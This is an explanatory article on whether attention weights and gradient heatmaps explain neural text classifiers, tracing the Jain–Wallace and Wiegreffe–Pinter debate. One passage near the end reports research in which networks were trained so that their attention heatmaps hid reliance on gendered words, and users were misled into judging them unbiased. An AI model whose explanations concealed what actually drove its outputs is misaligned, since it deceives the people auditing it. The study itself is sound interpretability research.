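# Attention and gradient explanations of neural networks, and why they do not explain internal transformations

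## How a transformer processes a sentence and what the two kinds of heatmap measure

A neural network for language converts text into lists of numbers, processes them through many stages of arithmetic, and produces an output, such as a classification of a film review or the next word of a reply. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic. There are millions or billions of them, and they have no labels, so a person cannot tell by inspecting them why a particular input led to a particular output. Engineers who debug these networks, and people who must decide whether to rely on them, want a shorter account of how the network reached its output.

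The most familiar short account is a heatmap, which gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in the input one score for its supposed importance, usually shown as a shade of colour. Researchers also call heatmaps highlight explanations, saliency maps or feature attributions. Many of the scores come from attention weights, which the network computes on its way to the output, or from the gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to the input, which anyone with access to the network can compute afterwards. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still lists both as sources of token scores, along with methods that delete words or use a simpler model to approximate the network near a single input.

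Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether these heatmaps explain anything. Much of the argument depends on what each number measures, which depends on where in the computation the number arises.

### One sentence in a transformer classifier

The example in this section is a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, applied to the review "The film is not interesting". Modern language models are mostly transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to tasks such as classification, and the steps below follow the smaller of its two models, which has 12 layers and 110 million learned constants. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for a complete text-generating transformer, including its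 training and use, in fewer than 50 lines. The procedure is therefore fully known, but it is unclear what the learned constants do.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer ones are split into pieces. BERT puts a special classification token in front of the text, so the example has six positions, ignoring the separator that BERT adds at the end. For each token, the network looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the position. Without the second vector, the network could not distinguish one word order from another. The sum is the token's embedding. It does not yet depend on the surrounding words, so the embedding of "interesting" is the same whether the word before it is "not" or "very".

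Twelve encoder layers follow, all of the same form but each with its own constants. A layer first combines information across tokens and then transforms the vector at each position. Write $h_i$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters a layer. The attention part of the layer multiplies each $h_i$ by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value vector:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_i = W_K h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i .$$

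The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for that pair. The softmax function turns the scores into shares, and the shares weight a sum of value vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention weight: the share, between 0 and 1, with which position $j$ enters the weighted sum computed for position $i$. For any one $i$ the shares add up to 1. Vaswani and colleagues write the same three steps for the whole sentence at once as

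$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

Dividing by the square root of the key's length $d_k$ stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The concern was that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish, which hampers training. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, still uses the same expressions for scores and weights.

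As an invented example, suppose that the scores for the position of "interesting" are 2 for "not", 1 for "film" and for "interesting" itself, and 0 for the other three positions. The softmax then gives "not" a weight of 0.47, "film" and "interesting" 0.17 each, and the rest about 0.06 each. The vector $o_i$ at the position of "interesting" is the sum of the value vectors multiplied by these weights, so the value vector of "not" has the largest weight. The value vectors supply the content of this sum, and the queries and keys determine only the weights.

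BERT runs this calculation 12 times in parallel in every layer, with separate matrices each time. Each run is an attention head. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by one more learned matrix, which gives a single vector $a_i$ per position. The rest of the layer is

$$u_i = \mathrm{LN}(h_i + a_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{LN}\big(u_i + W_2\,\phi(W_1 u_i + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

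The addition $h_i + a_i$ is the residual connection. It adds attention's output to the vector at a position instead of replacing the vector, so the old content of "interesting" is kept along with whatever came from "not". Layer normalization (LN) subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each number by learned amounts. The remaining term is the feed-forward block, which expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each of them (in BERT, one that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero), and compresses the result back to 768. A second residual connection and a second normalization complete the layer.

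The output vector at each position is that position's hidden state, which is the input to the next layer. Of these operations, only attention moves information between positions. The residual connection, the normalization and the feed-forward block work on one position at a time. A network needs both kinds of operation to represent "not interesting" as negative. Attention can bring the value vector of "not" to the position of "interesting", but this only produces a sum of the two vectors, which later operations have to turn into a representation of the phrase's meaning.

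After the twelfth layer, the classifier computes a score $f_c$ for each label $c$ by multiplying the hidden state at the classification token by a learned vector for that label. A final softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Devlin and colleagues add nothing else to the pretrained network, so a classifier with two labels needs only 1,536 new weights. Training on the labelled reviews adjusts both these and all the pretrained weights. The classification of the whole review therefore depends on one vector, at a position that corresponds to no word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that this is a bottleneck, because other positions and intermediate layers hold useful information that this vector lacks.

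Models that generate text, such as the GPT series, use the same attention formula but differ in a few respects. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at "not" cannot contain information about the later word "interesting", though the reverse is possible. GPT-2 also normalizes each vector before the attention and feed-forward steps instead of after them, and some models use a simpler normalization that does not subtract the mean. The model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

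### The recurrent classifier of the 2019 experiments

Many of the best-known results about attention heatmaps come from recurrent networks, which are older than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) with a single attention layer on top. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network that processes tokens one at a time and carries a vector from each step to the next. Learned gates control how much of the old vector is kept and how much of the new token is added. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, then joins their two vectors at each position into a hidden state $h_t$. By the time the left-to-right LSTM computes its vector for "interesting", it has already processed "The film is not".

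Attention comes in only once, after the encoder has finished:

$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{softmax}_t\big(w^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q)\big), \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha).$$

Here $Q$ is a query, such as the encoded question in a question-answering task. The parameters $w$, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $\theta$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that there is no real query when the task is to classify a single text, so designers either train a constant vector in its place or drop the term. The weights multiply the hidden states directly, without separate value vectors.

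The BiLSTM has one attention weight per token, one step away from the output, so its weights can be plotted almost directly as a heatmap. BERT has 144 heads, and each computes 36 weights for the six positions of the example, which makes 5,184 in all. In both networks, each weight applies to a hidden state that already contains information from the context. Jain and Wallace therefore included a control, an encoder in which $h_t$ depends on token $t$ alone. They trained their networks on film reviews, tweets, news stories, hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 tokens, questions about short texts, and pairs of sentences in which the first may or may not imply the second.

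### Attention weights read as importance

Attention was first used in language processing for translation. Earlier neural translators encoded the source sentence as one fixed-length vector. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) instead had the translator compute a new weighted sum of the source hidden states for each word it produced. The paper plotted the weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French along the other, to show which source positions were "considered more important when generating the target word". The grids looked right. For example, when "European Economic Area" was translated as "zone économique européenne", the strongest weight for "zone" fell on "Area", two words further on, and the weights for the next two French words moved back through the English phrase.

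That success made it natural to read attention weights as explanations, and people carried this reading over to the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues mention as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and they observe that individual heads seem to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence. The weights are also convenient to use because they are positive, add up to 1, take no extra computation, and are part of the network's own computation rather than an outside estimate. The name "attention" encouraged the reading too. Jain and Wallace describe the resulting assumption, which earlier papers mostly left unstated, as the belief that the words with high weights are responsible for the output.

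Doubts about the practice arose early in machine translation, where it began. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention weights with word alignments from a conventional statistical tool and reported cases where the weights matched neither the tool's alignments nor intuition. Bilingual readers can at least check a translation model's weights against their knowledge of which words correspond, but there is no such independent standard for a sentiment classifier.

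Drawing an attention heatmap for a transformer requires choosing which of its thousands of attention weights to show. A common choice is to take the classification token's row, since the output score comes from that position, and compute its average or maximum over the heads. In the notation above, averaging gives token $j$ the heatmap score $\frac{1}{H}\sum_{m=1}^{H} \alpha^{(m)}_{\text{cls},j}$ for $H$ heads in one chosen layer. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a transformer with only one layer, where only that row affects the output. In a 12-layer network the other rows matter too, because they shape the hidden states from which the next layer computes its own weights.

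### Gradients with respect to the input

The second kind of heatmap came from the study of images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from a linear classifier, where the score is $w^\top x + b$ and the size of each entry of $w$ plainly shows how much the corresponding pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but near any particular input $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

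$$f_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

The derivative $w$ measures how fast the score changes when one input number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all the inputs. Simonyan and colleagues shaded each pixel by the size of its derivative, and the shading tended to fall on the object in the picture, although the network had learned only from labels for whole images. They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public competition. Their error was 46.4 percent, compared with the winner's 29.9 percent, but they had not trained the network on any boxes.

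Text needs one more step because each token $i$ is represented by an embedding vector $x_i$, so the derivative $g_i = \partial f_c / \partial x_i$ is also a vector, with as many entries as the embedding. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists the usual ways to reduce this vector to one score: its length, the sum of its entries, or its dot product with the embedding. Two of these have become standard.

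$$\text{gradient saliency: } \lVert g_i \rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \text{gradient} \times \text{input: } g_i \cdot x_i$$

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the first idea to language in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They displayed the absolute value of every entry of $g_i$, and for the sentence "I hate the movie" the saliency was concentrated on "hate" in all three of their recurrent networks. The dot product appeared slightly earlier, in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* by Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), who wanted a derivative with respect to the word itself. They represented a word as a column of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the dictionary, and showed that the derivative with respect to that 1 equals the dot product of the gradient and the word's vector. (In a transformer, this holds for the word's own vector, before the position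 is added.) Jain and Wallace's gradient measure is the absolute value of this dot product, computed with the attention weights held fixed, so it leaves out any effect a word has by changing those weights.

The two formulas can rank words in opposite orders. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, "interesting" has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 0.3), and "film" has the embedding (0.1, 0.2) and the gradient (0.6, 0.4). Gradient saliency ranks "film" higher, 0.72 to 0.58, while gradient × input ranks "interesting" higher, 0.70 to 0.14. Bastings and Filippova say that gradient saliency measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed, while gradient × input measures how much the actual input contributes to the output. They group integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the real input, with gradient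 × input.

Heatmaps also differ in whether their scores can be negative. Attention weights and vector lengths never are, so they cannot distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. Lopardo and colleagues compare several heatmaps of a sentence given to a sentiment classifier. All of them give a high score to "questionable". Gradient × input marks the word as a negative influence, as does LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one input. Only the attention heatmaps rank "popular" first.

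### Faithfulness, plausibility and the erasure test

When heatmaps disagree like this, a reader needs some idea of what would make one of them right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating two standards that earlier work often treated as one.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. If a classifier calls every review containing the word "not" negative and ignores everything else, a heatmap that marks only "not" is faithful. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to people. A heatmap that marks "not interesting" is plausible, even if the classifier based its verdict on the review's length. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination, and give the example of a judge who sees one alongside a prediction that a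 defendant will reoffend.

They also describe a system whose heatmaps mark random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the heatmaps than without them, but would learn nothing from them about the computation. So neither human approval nor human success can establish faithfulness. The same caution applies to agreement with human markings. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets in which annotators marked the passages that support each answer, makes it possible to measure that agreement, but Sun classes the result as evidence of plausibility.

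For faithfulness the usual instrument is the erasure test, which removes or masks supposedly important parts of the input and measures the change in the output. If a heatmap marks "not" as decisive, one deletes "not" and checks whether the review now comes out positive. For a single token with its embedding set to zero, the measured effect is

$$f_c(x_1,\dots,x_n) - f_c(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},0,x_{i+1},\dots,x_n).$$

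Erasure can also produce its own heatmaps. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied it to words and phrases, to single dimensions of word vectors, and to units inside the network. Researchers also use erasure to check heatmaps from other methods, commonly through two measures. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses without the marked tokens, and sufficiency tests whether the marked tokens alone preserve the prediction. Sun acknowledges a weakness in both measures, as do Bastings and Filippova. A sentence with missing tokens is unlike the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

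It also matters which model's output changes. Denil and colleagues used their saliency scores to keep only a fifth of the sentences in each film review. A classifier given these extracts was right 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 83.0 percent on full reviews and 73.2 percent on sentences picked at random. The scores therefore worked well for summarizing, but the classifier was a separate, simpler model, trained on its own. The figures show that the chosen sentences carry the reviewer's opinion, but not whether the original network relied on them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies and therefore fails somewhere, so it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs than whether it is faithful at all.

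### Which inputs mattered, and what the network did with them

So far we have treated a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered. One may also want to know how the network combined and transformed those parts. For example, one might ask how the vector for "interesting" changed once information from "not" had reached it, in which layer, and through which operation. A list with one number per token cannot show this, even when every number is correct.

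Li and colleagues introduced gradient saliency to language to study how networks build the meaning of a sentence from its words, including in cases of negation. They ran into a limit of the method themselves. Given "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", their simplest recurrent network produced high saliency for the second clause and almost none for the first. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it classified the second clause alone as confidently positive. The first clause must have determined the classification, even though it barely appeared in the heatmap. They attributed this to the gradient being a rough approximation in a highly nonlinear network. A better measure of importance might identify the clause that mattered, but it still would not explain how the network transforms the words into the meaning of the sentence.

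Two made-up classifiers show why. Both give "interesting" the value +2 and "boring" the value −2, and both treat a positive total as a good review. The first reverses the value of an adjective that follows "not", while the second adds −4 whenever "not" occurs. Both give "The film is not interesting" a total of −2. Deleting "not" changes each total by 4 points, and deleting "interesting" changes each by 2, the first to 0 and the second to −4. A heatmap of the sizes of these changes is therefore the same for both classifiers, and accurate for both. Signed scores would separate them here, because deleting "interesting" raises one total and lowers the other, but the signs would still not reveal either rule. On "The film is not boring", the first classifier gives +2 and the second −6, a difference nobody could have predicted from the identical heatmaps.

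Bastings and Filippova recommend gradient methods over attention for finding the important tokens, but they write that scores for single tokens count as an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

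## The argument over whether attention weights show importance

A list of the most important tokens explains little, but an accurate one would still be useful. In 2019, Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights provide such a list, and concluded from experiments on twelve tasks that they largely do not. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that the experiments had not settled the question.

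Jain and Wallace assume that attention weights must meet two conditions to be a faithful explanation. The first, consistency, is that tokens with high attention weights should also rank highly on other measures of importance. The second, exclusivity, is that different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the alternative weights explain it as well as the original ones do.

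One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a film review that contains the words "what a waste of time". The network gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention heatmap highlights "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed a second set of attention weights that highlights "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Someone who saw only the second heatmap would conclude that "was" had determined the prediction.

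### Agreement with gradients and deletions

To test consistency, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other token scores. One was the absolute value of gradient × input, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was a leave-one-out score: they deleted one word, ran the network again and recorded how far the output moved. Their measure of movement was the total variation distance (TVD) between the old and new output probabilities,

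$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\tfrac12\sum_i|\hat y_{1i}-\hat y_{2i}| ,$$

which for a classifier with two labels is simply the change in the probability of either label.

They compared the scores by Kendall's τ, which depends only on how the scores rank the tokens. It takes every pair of tokens in a text and counts the pairs that both scores put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders ($D$):

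$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and −1 means reversed rankings. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that both scores put 70 percent of the pairs in the same order.

The table shows the mean correlation between attention weights and the other scores for eight of the twelve tasks. Jain and Wallace report a separate mean for each class, so some cells give a range. In the control encoder, each hidden state depends on a single word.

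| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, control encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes, from hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Acute or chronic anemia, from hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
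| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Across all twelve tasks, the mean correlation between attention weights and gradients ranges from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the control encoder. Both ends of the control encoder's range come from question answering, where it performs much worse than the BiLSTM. On the classification tasks, where the two perform about equally well, its correlations are between 0.65 and 0.81, so the gap between the encoders does not depend on the control encoder performing poorly.

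Jain and Wallace acknowledge that Kendall's τ counts every pair of tokens equally, so hundreds of irrelevant words in arbitrary order can lower it even if the scores agree on the few words that matter. They give two reasons to doubt that this accounts for the low figures, both based on higher correlations that irrelevant words should also have lowered. Gradient and leave-one-out scores agree with each other better than either agrees with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. Attention in the control encoder also correlates better with leave-one-out scores than attention in the BiLSTM does, by about 0.375 on average.

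The difference between the encoders suggests a cause, and the formula for the output shows how it could work. The classifier computes $\hat y=\sigma(\theta\cdot\sum_s\alpha_s h_s)$. With the weights held fixed, the gradient score of token $t$ is proportional to

$$\Big|\sum_s \alpha_s\,\theta^\top\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}\,x_t\Big| .$$

In the control encoder, only the hidden state at position $t$ depends on $x_t$, so the sum has a single term and the score becomes $\alpha_t$ multiplied by a quantity that concerns word $t$ alone. Some agreement between attention and gradients therefore follows from the arithmetic. In a BiLSTM, changing "not" can change the hidden states at every position, so the gradient score of "not" includes the attention weights at all positions, and its own weight appears in only one of the terms.

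Jain and Wallace proposed the same cause: the network assigns weights to hidden states that every word may have influenced, but the heatmap shows them over the words. The control encoder's high correlations are therefore weak evidence for attention heatmaps in general. They suggest that attention weights apply to words as long as each hidden state represents only one word.

### Different weights with the same prediction

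To test exclusivity, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network's hidden states and changed only the attention weights that multiply them. In one experiment, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For the "waste of time" review, it was 0.006. In many other texts, one word also had a large weight, but shuffling hardly changed the prediction.

In the other experiment they searched for the most different set of weights that would leave the prediction nearly unchanged. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD),

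$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\tilde\alpha)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\alpha\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\alpha+\tilde\alpha),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p_t\log(p_t/q_t)$. The JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets put all their weight on different tokens. The search maximized the JSD while keeping the TVD of the output within a tolerance of 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers. For many texts it found weights close to the maximum difference. Texts in which one word had a very high weight were somewhat harder to attack, but the trend was weak.

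The output formula also shows how such weights can exist. Because $\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t=\sum_t\alpha_t(\theta\cdot h_t)$, the classifier's score is a weighted average of one number per position, so the weights affect it only if those numbers differ. Suppose a BiLSTM has processed "The film is not interesting", and each hidden state holds so much information about the whole sentence that these numbers all lie between −4.2 and −4.0. Then the probability of a positive review stays between 0.015 and 0.018 whatever the weights are. The search could move all the weight to "The" and stay within the tolerance.

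The main exception in the experiments fits this account. When the network classified a patient as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and the search found only weights similar to the original ones. When it classified a patient as not diabetic, the search found very different weights. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words in the records are almost conclusive evidence of diabetes, so the probability falls when those words lose their weight. The mean correlations with gradients do not reveal this exception, as they are 0.38 for the positive cases and 0.47 for the negative ones.

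Jain and Wallace's conclusion is narrower than their title. They write that nobody can infer from a heatmap that the network made its prediction *because* it attended to certain words, especially if a complex encoder comes before the attention layer. They grant that gradients and deletions are not the ground truth, and that how strongly attention should correlate with them is subjective. They also grant that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights their search found, and that a prediction may have several acceptable explanations.

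### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing and did not contest them. Both of their objections concern exclusivity.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the attention layer, the encoder and the output layer depend on one another because they are trained together. Jain and Wallace broke this dependence when they replaced the attention weights directly, separately for each text. They showed that other weights would give the same output, but not that any trained network would produce those weights.

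This is a good objection to treating the substituted weights as an equally good explanation, since the network never computed them. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that the original weights did not cause the output. If the output stays the same under almost any weights, the original ones did not determine it, whether or not another trained network could have produced the alternatives.

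Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that people use attention as "an explanation; not the explanation". An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search for alternative attention weights could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output number. They find it unsurprising that many combinations succeed, and deny that a second explanation makes the first one false.

Whether that is enough depends on the purpose of the explanation. Two plausible accounts of a decision can coexist, and Wiegreffe and Pinter note that only human judges could assess them. But Jain and Wallace were asking which tokens were responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement under that stricter meaning, and they designed their own experiments to test it more fairly.

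### Uniform weights and random seeds

They used six of the two-label classification tasks and the same kind of BiLSTM, and reported F1 scores. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of the network's positive predictions that are correct and the share of truly positive texts that it labels as positive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test was to fix all the attention weights at the same value and train the network again. This lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts. The largest loss was on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped AG News and the baseball and hockey task. They kept the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of single sentences from film reviews, as a borderline case, because F1 fell only from 0.831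 to 0.822.

This weakens part of the original evidence, because a network that does not need its attention weights would probably not be sensitive to shuffling them. But it does little to justify using attention heatmaps on such tasks, since the heatmaps look the same whether or not the network needs attention, and one can only find out by retraining it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next measured how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs, using eight networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial values of the learned constants. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but they varied a lot between networks for the negative diabetes cases. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those cases were therefore less remarkable than they seemed.

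The seed result can support either side of the argument. It weakens the claim that the adversarial search had found something unusual. But in a talk on the paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves list it as a bad sign if trained networks make similar predictions with different attention weights. A doctor who retrained the diabetes classifier with a new seed could get a different heatmap even if the prediction stayed the same.

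### Attention weights as guides for a model without context

The third experiment checked whether the weights carry information about individual words. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the BiLSTM with a simple network that transforms each word's embedding without access to its neighbours. They trained and tested this network with fixed attention weights taken from other sources, including the BiLSTM, to combine its word vectors. If the BiLSTM's weights mark informative words, they should improve the simple network's predictions.

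The table gives the F1 scores. The last column uses weights from adversarial networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained for their final experiment.

| Task | Uniform weights | Weights the model learned itself | Weights from the BiLSTM | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
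| IMDb | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights did better on all four tasks than uniform weights or the weights that the context-free model learned. The gain over uniform weights was large for diabetes, from 0.404 to 0.753, and tiny for SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the learned weights are not arbitrary and encode some measure of a word's importance that does not depend on a particular model.

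That independence also limits the test as a measure of faithfulness. A second model's success shows that the highlighted words are good evidence for the label, but not that the BiLSTM relied on them as separate words. Denil and colleagues' extracts from film reviews had the same limitation. Also, the BiLSTM computed the weights after processing the whole text, so the weights can carry some information about context into the second model.

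### Adversaries trained end to end

The last experiment repaired the flaw that Wiegreffe and Pinter had criticized. Instead of changing weights by hand for each text, they trained a complete new network to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights. For each training text the adversary $a$ and the base network $b$ enter the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b).$$

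Training minimizes this quantity, which favors similar outputs and dissimilar attention weights, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The same learned parameters must now be used for every text, which leaves far less freedom than searching for attention weights separately for each one.

On all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found such an adversary whose weights differed from the original's by a JSD of more than 0.4 on average, with an F1 score about as high as the original's. On IMDb, the JSD reached 0.615 at an F1 of 0.905, but on the diabetes task F1 fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646. They concede that most of their results support the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but say that Jain and Wallace's version considerably exaggerates the effect. For a review that begins "brilliant and moving performances", the search on the single text had put all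 the weight on one word, whereas the trained adversary still spread its weight over several.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main argument against these adversaries is that their attention weights guide the context-free model poorly. On SST and IMDb, the model did much worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform ones. On the diabetes task, it did better with the adversary's weights than with uniform ones, but far worse than with the BiLSTM's. They infer that attention weights from ordinary training contain some information about which words matter, and that this information is lost in the adversary's weights.

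Anemia is the exception, because the adversary's weights guided the model as well as the original ones, with an F1 of 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data. Most of the patients have chronic anemia, the positive label, and a handful of words tend to identify positive cases, so an adversary cannot easily avoid weighting them. Its weights also stayed closer to the original, at a JSD of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other tasks. The explanation is reasonable, but the gap in JSD is modest and they did not test the explanation separately. The task also leaves little room for different weights to produce different scores, because a classifier that called every case chronic would already have an F1 of about 0.78 on the test set, and uniform weights bring the context-free model to 0.873.

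The IMDb figures are more informative about what attention weights mean. With the setting used to produce the guide weights, the adversary classified reviews as well as the original network, although its attention weights were almost useless to a model without context. The adversary must therefore have obtained the information from its hidden states, which can contain evidence from other words in the review. Ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words, but a network of the same design can predict equally well without weighting them heavily.

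### What remains of the two premises

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the consistency premise, which requires attention weights to agree with other measures of importance, and the finding that BiLSTM attention does not meet it. Their reply was directed at the experiments on alternative weights, as Lopardo and colleagues observe. Later researchers have disputed whether agreement between methods is a fair test, but neither side raised that objection in 2019.

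The premise that an explanation must be exclusive holds only in a restricted form. A heatmap can still be a plausible account even if other weights give the same output, and weights that no network would produce are weak evidence against the ones a network did produce. But the adversarially trained models are a problem for anyone who wants the single faithful account of how inputs led to an output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say these models should give such researchers pause.

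Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions about faithfulness. Jain and Wallace assume that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, so they look for conflicting explanations of the same decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way. Under this assumption, their own adversarial models are counter-examples to the faithfulness of attention, because they reproduce the original model's predictions with different attention heatmaps.

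A defender of attention can reject the assumption, because the adversary is a different network with a differently trained encoder, and its unusual weights may correctly describe an unusual computation. But this defence removes much of the heatmaps' appeal. If the meaning of a weight depends on what the encoder has put into the hidden state, nobody can interpret the weight without also examining the encoder.

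The two sides agree on this point more than the titles of their papers suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter's plain-language account of their work, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), gives the example of a vector at the position of "movie" that comes 80 percent from "movie" and 20 percent from "the" and "good". A high weight on that vector, they write, does not mean that the word "movie" alone is important. They also acknowledge that very different weights can support the same prediction, though less often than others had claimed, and they caution against drawing one conclusion for all tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter soon worked with Jain and Wallace, from the other side of the debate, on *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020).

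### Later verdicts

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough review of the dispute. Some of the work it covers strengthens the case against attention. Serrano and Smith, for example, found that removing what attention ranks highest changes the decision less often than removing what gradients rank highest. Pruthi and colleagues went further than the 2019 work on trained adversaries. They trained networks on gender-biased data and penalized any attention weight on words such as pronouns. The networks still used those words, but the heatmaps no longer showed them, and users concluded that the networks were unbiased.

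Other work suggests that the 2019 papers focused on the wrong tasks. Bibal and colleagues describe a study by Vashishth and colleagues in which attention over a single text, as in sentiment classification, acted much like a gate, controlling how much of each vector passed through. Changing the learned weights seriously hurt performance only in networks with self-attention or in tasks that involve a second text, such as translation and sentence comparison. In those cases, the weights also correlated with other measures of importance. Bastings and Filippova likewise warn that findings from text classification may not apply to tasks where attention is crucial.

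Jain and Wallace's figures only partly support this view. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed that shuffling the weights had more effect for questions about news articles. But attention weights correlated no better with gradients on tasks with two texts, where the correlations were 0.17 to 0.30 for question answering and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentence pairs. A model can therefore need attention to perform well even if its attention weights don't rank words as gradients do.

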